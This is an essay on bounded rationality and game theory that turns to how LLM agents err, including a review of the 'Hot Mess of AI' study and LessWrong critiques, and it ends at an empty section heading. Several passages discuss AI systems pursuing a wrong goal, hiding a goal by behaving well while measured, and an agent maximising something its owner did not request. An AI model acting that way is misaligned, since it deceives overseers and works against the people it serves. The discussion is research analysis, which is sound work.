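A satisficer and a maximiser can behave identically. Suppose that offers for an item arrive one at a time, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that the seller pays 0.02 to see each one. Is an offer of r good enough to accept? The next offer will beat it with probability 1 − r, and will be better by (1 − r)/2 on average when it does. The expected improvement from one more look is therefore (1 − r)²/2. The seller should accept r once this is no more than the cost of looking:

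(1 − r)²/2 = 0.02, so (1 − r)² = 0.04 and r = 0.8

The best rule is to take the first offer above 0.8. One offer in five qualifies, so the seller sees five on average and spends 0.10. The accepted offer averages 0.90, which leaves 0.80. Other cutoffs do worse, but only slightly unless they are far from 0.8.

| Takes the first offer above | Average offers seen | Average offer accepted | Average left after costs |
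|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.575 |

This seller would look like a satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.8, but needed to know the range of offers, their probabilities and the cost of each look to work out that level.

Simon did a similar calculation in an appendix to his paper, showing that the lowest price a house seller should accept today is the average price they would get by refusing and continuing optimally. Suppose one offer arrives on each of three days, each equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and the seller must take the third if they refuse the first two. The third offer averages $15,000, so the seller should accept no less than that on the second day. A seller who follows this rule after refusing the first offer will get $16,250 on average,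 so that is the lowest price to accept on the first day. The calculation needs almost complete information about future offers. Simon expected a seller without it to start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust the price, "without ever making probability calculations".

The two approaches give different results if the information is wrong. Suppose offers in the first example never exceed 0.7. A seller who calculated 0.8 and sticks to it will wait forever, paying 0.02 each time, but one who starts at 0.8 and lowers the standard by 0.1 after each refusal will accept something by the ninth offer at the latest. A more careful optimiser would revise its estimate of the range as offers arrived, but it would have to start with a probability for every possible range, which would make the calculation much longer.

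### Optimising with the cost of thought included

The phrase "bounded rationality" has therefore come to cover two ideas. The first is that agents still optimise, but account for the resources that information and thought require. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian quote the statistician I. J. Good, who described this in 1971 as maximising expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs". The second is that agents don't optimise at all. People usually associate Simon with the second idea, but Russell and Subramanian also quote a 1976 paper in which he described the overall problem as finding the best decision "net of computational costs".

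Economists have mostly developed the first idea. George Stigler analysed shoppers who weigh the money they might save at another shop against the trouble of going there. Christopher Sims's theory of rational inattention treats attention as a limited resource that people allocate optimally. It can explain why someone doesn't spend less as their bank balance falls, even though they could check it for free.

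The psychologists Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the idea to mental effort of every kind. They ask which heuristic, or simple decision procedure, a person should use in a given situation. Slightly simplified, their answer is

h* = argmax over h in H of { E[u(result) | h] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ) | h] }

H is the set of heuristics that the person's brain can run, and E is an average over what might happen. The first term is the expected utility of the decision a heuristic produces. The second is the expected cost of using the heuristic, which depends on the time it takes (t), the mental resources it occupies (ρ) and what those resources are worth elsewhere (λ). The best heuristic, h*, is the one for which the first term minus the second is largest.

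For example, suppose that reading every clause of twenty insurance policies takes ten hours and leads to a choice worth 100 on average, while comparing only the prices takes half an hour and leads to a choice worth 92. If an hour of the buyer's attention is worth 5, it is rational to compare only the prices, which yields 92 − 2.5 = 89.5, whereas reading everything yields 100 − 50 = 50. If an hour is worth only 0.5, it is rational to read everything, which yields 95, whereas comparing prices yields 91.75.

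On this view, many apparent biases may be sensible ways to save effort. Lieder and Griffiths point to a proof that satisficing with an adjustable aspiration level is the best possible strategy in some problems where getting information takes time or effort. However, they think it is too early to say how closely people match the formula, and some of the evidence they cite shows a mismatch. In experiments where participants earn points for judging quickly and accurately which way most of a set of dots is moving, people gather more evidence before answering than they should to earn the most points per second.

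The approach has a weakness similar to the problem of redescribed outcomes, because a researcher who sets the assumed limits on thinking after seeing the behaviour can make almost any habit look optimal. Lieder and Griffiths recommend revising those limits when a prediction fails, so their method is a real test only if separate evidence, such as measurements of memory or reaction time, restricts the revisions.

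### Doing without optimisation

Simon considered treating satisficing as optimisation with search costs, but decided against it. He wrote that if people knew those costs and had weights for comparing different goals, they could calculate how persistent to be. But people generally don't know these things, so they need simpler methods.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and others have built on this by studying ecological rationality, which is how well a strategy suits the environment in which people use it. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, argue that the value of satisficing depends on the kind of problem. In a casino game, the player can know every outcome and its probability, so a satisficer can at best do as well as someone who calculates correctly. Other problems are well defined but too large for anyone to solve exactly. Chess, for example, has about 10¹²⁰ possible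 games, more than there are atoms in the universe.

In some problems, nobody can list the possible outcomes in advance. Savage, who extended expected utility theory to personal probabilities, gave the example of planning a picnic and warned against applying his theory to such cases. An optimiser can still invent a list of outcomes and find the best plan for it, but that plan may work less well in practice than a rule of thumb, as it did for the seller who expected offers up to 1. Artinger and colleagues therefore recommend testing strategies against each other on data not used to design them, and scoring them by measures such as profit or accuracy.

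This brings back a little of what the approach rejects, since choosing the most profitable strategy in a contest is also a kind of maximising. Simon accepted this, writing that anyone comparing the rationality of two procedures will usually need a broader standard that covers both. The disagreement is mostly about whether the person choosing is the one who optimises, and whether anyone has the information to do so.

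Whether real agents can reach the ideal also affects how to interpret their mistakes. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who catalogued many biases in human judgement, kept expected utility as the standard and treated departures from it as errors. Simon objected that "bounded rationality is not irrationality", because the standard assumes conditions that people often don't face. For a mechanism designer, a departure matters if it changes the outcome, whatever its cause, and not every departure does. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder simulated a market in which programs made random bids and offers, limited only by their budgets, and the goods still went largely to the traders who valued them most.

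### Deciding how long to think

An agent that tries to optimise while accounting for the time and effort of thinking faces a new difficulty, known as the regress objection. Suppose a chess player with ten minutes left wonders whether to spend three of them examining a sacrifice. The answer depends on what the examination would reveal, which the player can't know without doing it. They could estimate its value, but that takes time too, so they might first ask whether the estimate is worth making. A player who tried to optimise at every stage would never move, so to move at all they must leave some stage unoptimised.

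Russell and Subramanian rejected several standards of rationality for related reasons. A program might eventually return the move that would have been best when it began thinking, but a chess program of this kind could take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A program might instead choose the best sequence of computations for each decision. However, finding that sequence is often harder than the original problem, and it also takes time. Their solution was to optimise the whole program, in advance, and leave individual decisions alone. They call an agent bounded-optimal if it runs the program

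l* = argmax over l in L of V(l, M, E)

M is the machine, L is the set of programs it can run, and E is the range of environments in which it will work, with their probabilities. V is the average utility of everything that happens when the machine runs program l. Thinking time needs no separate term, because the world carries on while the program runs. A chess program that thinks for too long loses on time, and V includes that loss.

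Bounded optimality is always attainable. A computer with eight megabytes of memory holds 67,108,864 binary digits, so it can store only a finite, though enormous, number of different programs. At least one of them has the best average result in tournament chess, but nobody knows which. It might contain a fixed rule such as "stop after three minutes", which works well overall and badly in some games. A bounded-optimal agent can therefore make a mistake that another second of thought would have prevented, even though no other program the computer can store would do better on average.

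In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, a machine has three procedures for choosing an action, and a deadline is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. The machine gets nothing if it hasn't finished by the deadline.

| Procedure | Running time | Value of its answer | Chance of finishing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 seconds | 0.2 | 80% | 0.16 |
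| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Slow | 7 seconds | 0.7 | 30% | 0.21 |

The slow procedure gives the best answers but is a poor choice, although it would be the right one if the machine knew that the deadline would come after exactly eight seconds. The medium procedure is worth 0.25, and no sequence of the three procedures does better. In a simulation of a machine that reads addresses on letters, Russell and Subramanian found that a well-chosen sequence of neural networks performed about 7% better than the best single network at the most productive speed, with no extra hardware.

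Someone still has to find the best program, and that search also takes time and computation. Lieder and Griffiths reply that for people, evolution, childhood development and learning have already done most of the searching, so nobody has to repeat it for each decision. That stops the regress inside the agent, but it doesn't guarantee that the search succeeded. Russell and Subramanian admit that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve beyond simple agents. They also define a looser standard, which a program meets if running it on a machine faster by some constant factor would let it match the best program on the original machine.

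An agent's limits can change what game theory predicts it will do, as well as cause it to make mistakes. Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma a known number of times. Unlimited reasoners will defect in the last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that players with limited memory can sustain cooperation in equilibrium. In the simplest case, the players can't count the rounds, so neither can plan to defect only in the last one.

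Simon argued in 1959 that a perfectly adapted agent's behaviour depends only on its goals and its environment, but that to predict a limited agent in a complex or fast-changing environment, we also need to know how it works inside. This is why economists have built models of imperfect play, such as quantal response equilibrium, in which players usually favour better options but sometimes choose worse ones, and level-k reasoning, in which players reason only a few steps about what the others will do.

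### The difficulty of finding an equilibrium

Some limits apply to any computer. In 1950 John Nash proved that every game with a finite number of players and strategies has an equilibrium if players can choose at random. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, both players choose each option a third of the time at equilibrium. But his proof doesn't give a fast way to find an equilibrium of a large game.

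There may be no efficient way to find a Nash equilibrium. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 2006 that the problem is "PPAD-complete". PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be very hard to find.

A typical problem of this kind involves a vast network of points joined by one-way links. Each point has at most one link in and one link out. You are given a point with a link out and none in, and you must find another point where a path starts or ends. Such a point must exist. If you follow the links from your starting point, you can't return to a point you have already visited, because that would give it a second link in, or give the starting point its first. The network is finite, so your path must end. If each point's label has 100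 binary digits, there could be about 10³⁰ points, and a computer that followed a billion links a second might need 40 trillion years. Nobody has found a method that is fast on every such network.

Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou showed how to turn any puzzle of this kind into a game whose equilibria give the solution. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes this as a game in which every equilibrium carries out the steps of a computer circuit. A fast method for finding equilibria would therefore solve every problem in PPAD quickly. The first proof used games with four players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon proved the same result for two.

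Accepting an approximate answer helps only a little. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) proved that no method can quickly get as close as we like to equilibrium in every two-player game, unless all PPAD problems are easy. It also proved, under a similar assumption, that slightly altering the payoffs at random doesn't make the problem easy, so the difficulty doesn't depend on a few games with exact payoffs. A faster method exists if we allow each player to still gain up to a small fixed amount by switching strategies, but its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the game's size. Aviad Rubinstein later showed that much faster methods are unlikely when that amount is small enough.

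These worst-case results mean that no procedure can find an equilibrium quickly in every game, if PPAD problems are as hard as most specialists believe. That includes the procedure by which traders in a market adjust to each other, since a computer could simulate the traders. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* argues that economists who care that equilibria exist should also care that they are hard to find.

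However, a worst-case result doesn't show that the games people play are hard. Ann and Bob's game has only nine cells, so its equilibria can be found by hand. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, standard methods find equilibria efficiently, which is one reason researchers could nearly solve a form of poker. A designer can often avoid the difficulty by choosing a mechanism with a dominant strategy, such as a second-price auction.

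### Faster machines

Someone who expects AI agents to act as maximisers can accept all of this and reply that the shortfall will become too small to matter. In the deadline example, the original machine gets 0.25, while an infinitely fast one would get 0.7. A machine twice as fast as the original could finish the slow procedure in 3.5 seconds and would get 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455, and one ten times as fast would get about 0.65. Russell and Subramanian excluded computers powerful enough to calculate the ideal decision in time, because bounded optimality adds nothing in that case.

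This works if the problem stays the same. But suppose the deadline arrives because a rival takes the deal first. If the rival's machine also becomes ten times faster, the deadline will fall somewhere within the next second instead of the next ten. The expected value will then return to 0.25, so neither machine will be any closer to the ideal despite the extra speed.

Rivals also make each other harder to predict. One program can predict another by running a copy of it, but that takes at least as long as the other program takes to decide. Two programs can't both predict each other this way, however fast they are, because each would have to wait for the other to finish. They need some shortcut, which may give a wrong prediction.

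Problems can grow too. Simon's estimate for chess implies about 32 possibilities for each turn, so a computer that checked every line of play would need to be about 1,000 times faster (32 × 32) to look one move further ahead for each player. In the auction of 20 radio licences, a computer a thousand times faster could value every package of 30 licences in the time it used to take for 20. If the government sold 40, the bidder would need another thousandfold increase in speed. Better methods help much more than speed, as Simon's reduction from 10²⁴ lines to fewer than 100 suggests, but they work by leaving out possibilities and can miss the best move.

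A faster computer also can't supply information that nobody has. If it assumes offers range from 0 to 1, it will find the optimal acceptance price sooner, but if that price is above 0.7 and real offers never exceed 0.7, it will still wait forever.

The reply is therefore strongest for mechanisms with simple, fixed tasks. Better computers don't lengthen a family's list of schools or the reasoning behind an honest bid in a second-price auction. The reply is weakest in contests between agents of similar ability and in markets that grow more complex as participants become more skilled. In such a market, an AI agent could trade far better than any human and still fall far short of maximising utility.

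## The case that AI agents err in ways of their own

A chess player short of time makes mistakes because thinking is slow. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may also make mistakes for reasons that have no close human counterpart. They learn by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text, including worked answers to many textbook game theory problems. They can also answer the same question differently when asked again. If these features shape their errors, a designer can't predict what AI agents will do by assuming that they maximise utility perfectly or that they behave like people who think faster.

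### Recall instead of calculation

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that people and LLMs depart from game theory for different reasons. Researchers have begun to use LLMs as cheap substitutes for human subjects in economics experiments, and Teo wants to know when this works. He writes a person's decision as

y = y* + δ

Here y* is the choice the standard theory of the game prescribes, often a Nash equilibrium, and δ is the gap between y* and what the person does. In the first-price auction with two bidders whose values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, a bidder who values the item at 10 should bid 5. If a person bids 7, δ is 2. Following Simon, Teo attributes the gap to limited computation, which makes people fall back on reference points and shortcuts.

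An LLM may be able to reach y* without computing it. Textbooks, lecture notes and exam answers explain the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games at length, and a model can reassemble those explanations. Teo therefore predicts that δ will be close to zero for LLMs in well-known games. In an unfamiliar game the model has to compute y* and will make errors, but these should depend on which familiar games the new one resembles.

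*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) gives some support to the idea that AI agents err in ways of their own. Earlier researchers had found that LLMs often choose equilibrium actions in classic games. When the experimenters removed the names and stories and showed a model random tables of payoffs, its performance fell to 34% on tables with two options per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. Larger tables take more work, so limited computation could explain part of the decline, but it can hardly explain failure on a table with four cells. Even after training on freshly generated tables, which left nothing to memorise, performance dropped sharply at about twelve options per player.

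An AI agent can also fail to act on its own stated beliefs, an error that looks even less human. For *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini what it expected its opponent to do, then compared its move with the best response to that expectation. Following its stated belief would have raised its expected payoff in 8.5% of trials when each player had two options, and in 28.1% when each had three. Choosing the best of three options, given a belief about the opponent, takes a few multiplications, which are trivial for a model of this kind. The researchers also found a bias towards particular option letters, which have nothing to do with the payoffs.

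Other evidence counts against Teo, including a 2023 experiment that he cites himself. In it, GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, cooperated in 65% of one-off Prisoner's Dilemmas, compared with 37% for people. The game is among the most common in textbooks, and the textbook answer is to defect, so the model was further from y* than people were. Teo could reply that the training text also contains plenty of praise for cooperation. But unless he specifies in advance which text a model will draw on, his theory can explain any result.

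*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) offers the opposite interpretation. It tested LLMs in rock-paper-scissors and Prisoner's Dilemma experiments designed for human subjects, and took the models' similarities to human players as a sign that they had absorbed human-like strategic reasoning.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, pose a further difficulty for Teo because they clearly do compute. He replies that their limits differ from people's. In level-k terms, people usually reason one or two steps about their opponents, even with plenty of time and paper. A reasoning model's depth depends on how much computation it may use and how much text it can handle at once. Its errors should therefore shrink when it is allowed more computation, jump when a problem exceeds the text it can handle, and stay the same whether the opponent is a named person or an anonymous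 crowd.

### Four tests for human-like error

Teo defines δ as any gap between behaviour and the theory, so finding a gap proves nothing. He proposes four tests of whether the gap has the structure he expects in people.

- Dependence on circumstances: δ should vary with features such as the type of game, the stakes, the framing and whether the opponent is identifiable. A regression should reject the hypothesis that none of these matters, at the 5% significance level.
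- Asymmetry: the distribution of δ should lean in a direction that some psychological theory predicts, with a skewness above 0.5. If people hate losses more than they like gains, for example, the longer tail should be on the left when a game offers gains and on the right when it threatens losses.
- Dependence on the past: in a repeated game, a person's last choice should help predict the next one, even after allowing for the state of the game. An LLM's last choice shouldn't.
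- Robustness to wording: if researchers describe the same game in at least five equivalent ways, δ should barely change for people, with a standard deviation below 20% of its average. For an LLM that is drawing on remembered text, it should change more.

Teo also predicts that people will depart from the theory by at least half a standard deviation more when they face a named opponent than when they see only the behaviour of a group. His account of LLMs would be refuted if a model showed the human pattern in a famous game without being prompted to act human, or if a model showed it in a new game that researchers had searched for in the main public training datasets and not found.

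Teo proposed a framework but ran no experiments. The tests may also need fixing before anyone can use them. Suppose people overbid by 2 on average, and rewording the auction shifts this with a standard deviation of 0.3. The ratio of the standard deviation to the average is 0.15, so they pass the wording test. An LLM that overbids by 0.1 on average, with the same standard deviation, has a ratio of 3, so it fails badly even though rewording shifts its bids no more than people's. Teo also lists sensitivity to the wording of options as a possible human departure, which seems to conflict with a test that relies on people ignoring wording.

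Existing evidence may already count against the prediction about the past. *The Memory Curse* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that LLM cooperation in repeated games is "fragile and highly path-dependent", with models often unforgiving after an opponent defects. A model that reacts only to its opponent might still pass Teo's test, which allows for the state of the game. But an LLM's own previous moves are usually part of the text it is continuing, so they very likely influence what it does next.

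### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Researchers can also look for distinctive errors without comparing models to people. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the same questions to the same models many times and separated the mistakes that recurred from those that didn't. They made this distinction because it matters for safety. An AI system that competently pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same direction each time, while a "hot mess" will fail in many different ways.

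They used a standard statistical identity:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. For a set of questions, it is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors. A model that makes the same mistake every time scores 0, and one whose mistakes cancel out on average scores 1. Error-incoherence is unrelated to the axioms of expected utility, which concern preferences.

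The simplest case is a software test that a model's code either passes (1) or fails (0). Suppose it passes with probability p. The target is 1 and the average result is p, so

- error = p × (1 − 1)² + (1 − p) × (1 − 0)² = 1 − p
- bias² = (1 − p)²
- variance = p(1 − p)

The last two add up to (1 − p)(1 − p + p) = 1 − p, which is the error. Dividing the variance by the error gives p, so on a single test the model's error-incoherence equals its pass rate.

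| Pass rate | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

On pass-or-fail tests, error-incoherence is the chance that a model would pass if it retried one of its failures, picked at random. The model in the bottom row is by far the best and has the highest error-incoherence, because its rare failures are nearly all flukes. The model in the top row fails almost every time.

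Over several tests, the measure can distinguish models with the same average score. Suppose two models each pass half their attempts across two tests. If one always passes the first test and always fails the second, its error-incoherence is 0. If the other passes each test half the time, its error-incoherence is 0.5, and only this model would benefit from another attempt.

### Longer attempts and larger models

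Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. All date from the first half of 2025, so current models may behave differently. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), 500 real software problems from the SWE-bench benchmark, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being switched off. The researchers collected at least 30 samples per question in almost every case. For the science questions, the models made three attempts with each of ten sets of worked examples.

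Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or, on the software problems, with the number of actions it took. Difficult questions take longer, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate. In one extreme example, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

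The effect of model size was less clear. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size, but the trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer mistakes on every group of questions, but on the hardest group bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. Google's Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern on the general knowledge questions, while Meta's Llama 3 didn't show the rise.

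The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger models got closer to the bottom, and again their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues took this to mean that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably. The variance in this experiment came from different starting points, since a model that started twice from the same point would have followed the same path.

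*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports something similar for agents that use tools. Smaller models were often at least as consistent between runs as larger ones, and two years of model development had brought only small gains in overall reliability. Consistency matters for an agent that has to act repeatedly, because one that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

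Averaging several answers reduces variance but doesn't change bias. If a model has a bias² of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, its error-incoherence is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. The average of ten independent answers has a variance of 0.03, which lowers error-incoherence to 0.03/0.13, or about 0.23, and cuts the total error by about two thirds. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with o4-mini, averaging up to 32 answers. Giving models a larger reasoning budget also improved accuracy, and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The earlier result concerned attempts that happened to run long under the same budget, so the two findings are consistent.

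Averaging is difficult when an agent acts in the world, because it often can't undo one attempt and try another. It is easier in an auction, where a bidding agent can draft ten bids in private and submit their average.

### Criticisms and replies

The study drew criticism on the forum LessWrong within days. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), RobertM argued that the word "incoherent", which the researchers originally used on its own, misled readers. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of almost 1 even though it hardly ever goes wrong, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything can score 0. Calling the first model "incoherent" suggests that it is the confused one.

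Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's researchers, accepted part of this criticism. He apologised for a hastily written blog post about the study, and the team revised it to explain that the measure describes the make-up of errors, not their number. He defended the measure itself, arguing that AI companies work hard to reduce the number of errors but don't select for either kind, so it is worth asking which kind will remain.

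They also disagreed about the effect of model size. RobertM pointed out that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions, and thought that most of the experiments showed no change or a fall. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the three main comparisons showed a clear rise. However, those two were the bowl-shaped surface and a survey in which eleven people ranked animals, institutions, famous people and AI models by intelligence or by how well a single goal explained their behaviour. The third, which used LLMs on real questions, had mixed results. The revised blog post calls the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent, which seems right.

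The result about length is stronger, though critics disagree about what explains it. One commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* called it trivial, because harder tasks produce more mistakes. But mistakes can be consistent, so difficulty alone doesn't guarantee a rise in error-incoherence. For example, if a harder test lowers the pass rate from 90% to 50%, error-incoherence falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

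*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* makes a better objection. Perhaps a short argument can make only one wrong answer to a question look plausible, while a long argument can do this for any wrong answer. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering. This would weaken the claim that LLMs have a flaw of their own, but someone who relies on an agent for long tasks would face the same unpredictability.

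*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objects that the measure combines errors with different causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction it received thousands of words earlier, fail to look up something it needed to know, or have all the information and weigh its aims badly. The post proposes repeating the relevant instruction just before the decision, then offering the agent a chance to ask for more information, to see which failures disappear. It predicts that lost instructions cause most of the inconsistency. If so, much of the inconsistency is a memory problem and is little evidence of what the agent is trying to do.

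### Noise around a stable aim

An ideal maximiser with a single best option always picks it, so a model that picks it only 90% of the time is not one. But the model could still have a fixed utility function and carry out its plans unreliably. This matters to a mechanism designer because theories of imperfect play, such as quantal response equilibrium, assume stable preferences and noisy choices.

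A second-price auction shows what the noise costs. Suppose an item is worth 10 to an agent's owner and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. If the agent bids 10 + e, the mistake matters only when the rival's bid falls between 10 and 10 + e. For mistakes of up to 10 in either direction, the average loss is e²/40. Over many auctions this becomes

average loss = (bias² + variance)/40

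An agent that always bids 12 has a bias of 2 and no variance. An agent that bids 8 half the time and 12 half the time has no bias and a variance of 4. Both lose 0.1 per auction on average, but the first has an error-incoherence of 0 and the second has one of 1.

In this auction, the second agent's random errors around a stable value are less troublesome than the first agent's consistent overbidding. The owner can fix the second agent by averaging its draft bids, but averaging does nothing for the first. The first is also easier to exploit. A seller who knows that it always bids 12 can set a minimum price of 11.90, and the agent will then overpay by at least 1.90 whenever no rival outbids it. The same minimum price would make the second agent overpay only half as often.

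But variation between runs doesn't always have a stable value behind it. Suppose that in a third of its runs a model ranks plans X, Y and Z as the company director Alice did, in another third as Bob did, and in the rest as Carol did. Its preferences are coherent within each run. Over many runs, though, it chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, each two thirds of the time, so a majority vote among the runs would produce the same cycle as the board's vote. No single utility function with added noise fits these choices if the higher-utility option in each pair must win more often. Error-incoherence can't detect this problem because it is measured against a right answer, and a preference between plans has none.

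Some variation isn't error. Another commenter on RobertM's post noted that the best strategy in many games is to randomise. A rock-paper-scissors player who always chose rock would be consistent, but would lose to any opponent who noticed.

Consistent errors are just as ambiguous. A defender of the study argued in the same discussion that a capable system with a fixed wrong goal would fail consistently, so inconsistent failures are evidence, though extremely weak, that it has no such goal. RobertM replied that a system hiding its goal could behave well while anyone was measuring it. A consistent mistake may also reflect only a lack of skill. The agent that always bids 12 for an item worth 10 may have misunderstood the rules, or it may place a value of 2 on winning. In the second case, it could be perfectly maximising something its owner didn't ask for. It would then treat the item as worth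 12 in every kind of auction, whereas an agent that had misunderstood only the second-price rules would make mistakes only in second-price auctions.

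## Do the choices of AI models fit a stable utility function?

If an agent bids 12 for an item worth 10, one auction isn't enough to tell whether it misunderstood the rules or is maximising something its owner didn't ask for. Economists had the same problem with shoppers, whose desires nobody can observe, so they collected many choices and checked whether a single utility function could have produced them all. Researchers now apply this method, called revealed preference, and some less strict versions of it to language models.

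### Shopping at changing prices

Suppose an agent buys apples and pears. On Monday an apple costs 1 and a pear costs 2, and the agent buys one apple and two pears, or (1, 2), for 5. On Tuesday the prices swap and it buys (2, 1), again for 5. On each day the other day's basket would have cost only 4, so the agent could have bought it and had money left for more fruit. If the agent always wants more fruit, Monday's purchase implies that u(1, 2) is greater than u(2, 1) and Tuesday's implies the reverse, so no utility function u fits both purchases.

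The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out this pattern and longer versions of it. When an agent buys a basket, that basket is revealed preferred to every other basket the agent could have afforded. If x is revealed preferred to y, and y to z, then x is also revealed preferred to z. GARP requires that if x is revealed preferred to y, then x cost at least as much as y when the agent bought y.

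Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this is a complete test. As Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, explains, a set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if all of them maximise some utility function that is continuous, rises with every good and is concave (roughly, extra units never become more valuable as the agent gets more). To find such a function, a computer looks for a utility u and a positive number λ for each purchase, such that for any two purchases s and t

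uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of basket s at t's prices − cost of basket t at t's prices)

Here λₜ is the value of a little extra money at purchase t. For the fruit, both differences in cost are 4 − 5 = −1. Tuesday's utility would therefore have to be both lower and higher than Monday's, so the inequalities have no solution.

An agent can fail the test only if we assume that more is better. Without that assumption, an agent that was indifferent between all baskets would maximise its utility by buying anything, much like the twitching robot.

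Economists also measure how serious a violation is, using the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). They count a basket as affordable only if it cost at most a fraction e of what the agent spent. The CCEI is the largest e for which the purchases satisfy GARP. A perfectly consistent buyer scores 1, and the fruit buyer scores 0.8.

Yiting Chen and three colleagues gave this test to GPT-3.5 in 2023. The model divided budgets between two goods in decisions about risk, time, food and sharing with others. Its average score was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people's in comparable experiments. Andrews notes that the test used only two goods and fairly few budgets, which gave the model few chances to be inconsistent. If prices stay the same and only the budget changes, a buyer who spends everything can't fail the test. Andrews also cites a 2025 experiment in which telling a model to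 act as a specialist, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert, made its purchases much less consistent.

### Adding risk

Passing GARP shows that some utility function fits an agent's purchases. Expected utility also requires the agent to weigh each outcome by its probability, so experimenters test for it with lotteries.

Suppose you can have $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000. Now mix both options with an 80% chance of nothing, as *A model of discrete choice based on reinforcement learning under short-term memory* (2019) does in a test of this type. You now choose between a 20% chance of $3,000 and a 16% chance of $4,000. Independence requires the same preference in both cases, but many people take the sure $3,000 and then switch to the larger prize. Allais's pair of choices is closely related, and careful people also violate independence there, which may or may not be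 a mistake. According to *On rereading Savage* (2021), Paul Samuelson, Milton Friedman and Kenneth Arrow, who all later won Nobel prizes in economics, were among those who did so when Allais presented his paradox in 1952. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky confirmed the pattern in surveys published in 1979.

The textbook answers to Allais's questions may be in a language model's training data, so a fair test needs new questions. Tak and colleagues wrote some and found that models complied with the axioms more often when they reasoned before answering. With reasoning on, Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B chose gambles almost exactly by their average payoff. It weighted outcomes by close to their stated probabilities and showed little of the human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains.

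The same model strongly preferred a bet with a known 50% chance of winning to one with unknown odds. That preference is consistent with expected utility theory, since the model might think the unknown bet has less than a 50% chance of winning. But if the model still avoids the unknown bet after the winning and losing outcomes swap places, its choices violate the theory, because the two outcomes can't both be less than 50% likely.

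An agent's purchases can test its beliefs and utility together. Suppose a rain ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, and a dry ticket pays $1 if it doesn't. When rain tickets cost 60 cents and dry tickets cost 30, a cautious agent buys five rain tickets and two dry ones. When both cost 45 cents, it buys four rain tickets and ten dry ones.

In the first case, the agent pays double for extra money on a rainy day, when it will already have more than on a dry day. For someone who values each extra dollar less than the last, this makes sense only if rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather. The second purchase makes sense only if dry weather is at least as likely as rain, so no fixed belief about the weather fits both. The purchases still satisfy GARP, because the second basket would have cost $5.40 the first time, when the agent spent only $3.60.

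In 2015 Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found the exact condition that such purchases must meet to fit one set of beliefs and one concave utility function. Andrews found no study applying this condition to language models.

### Larger models and rarer cycles

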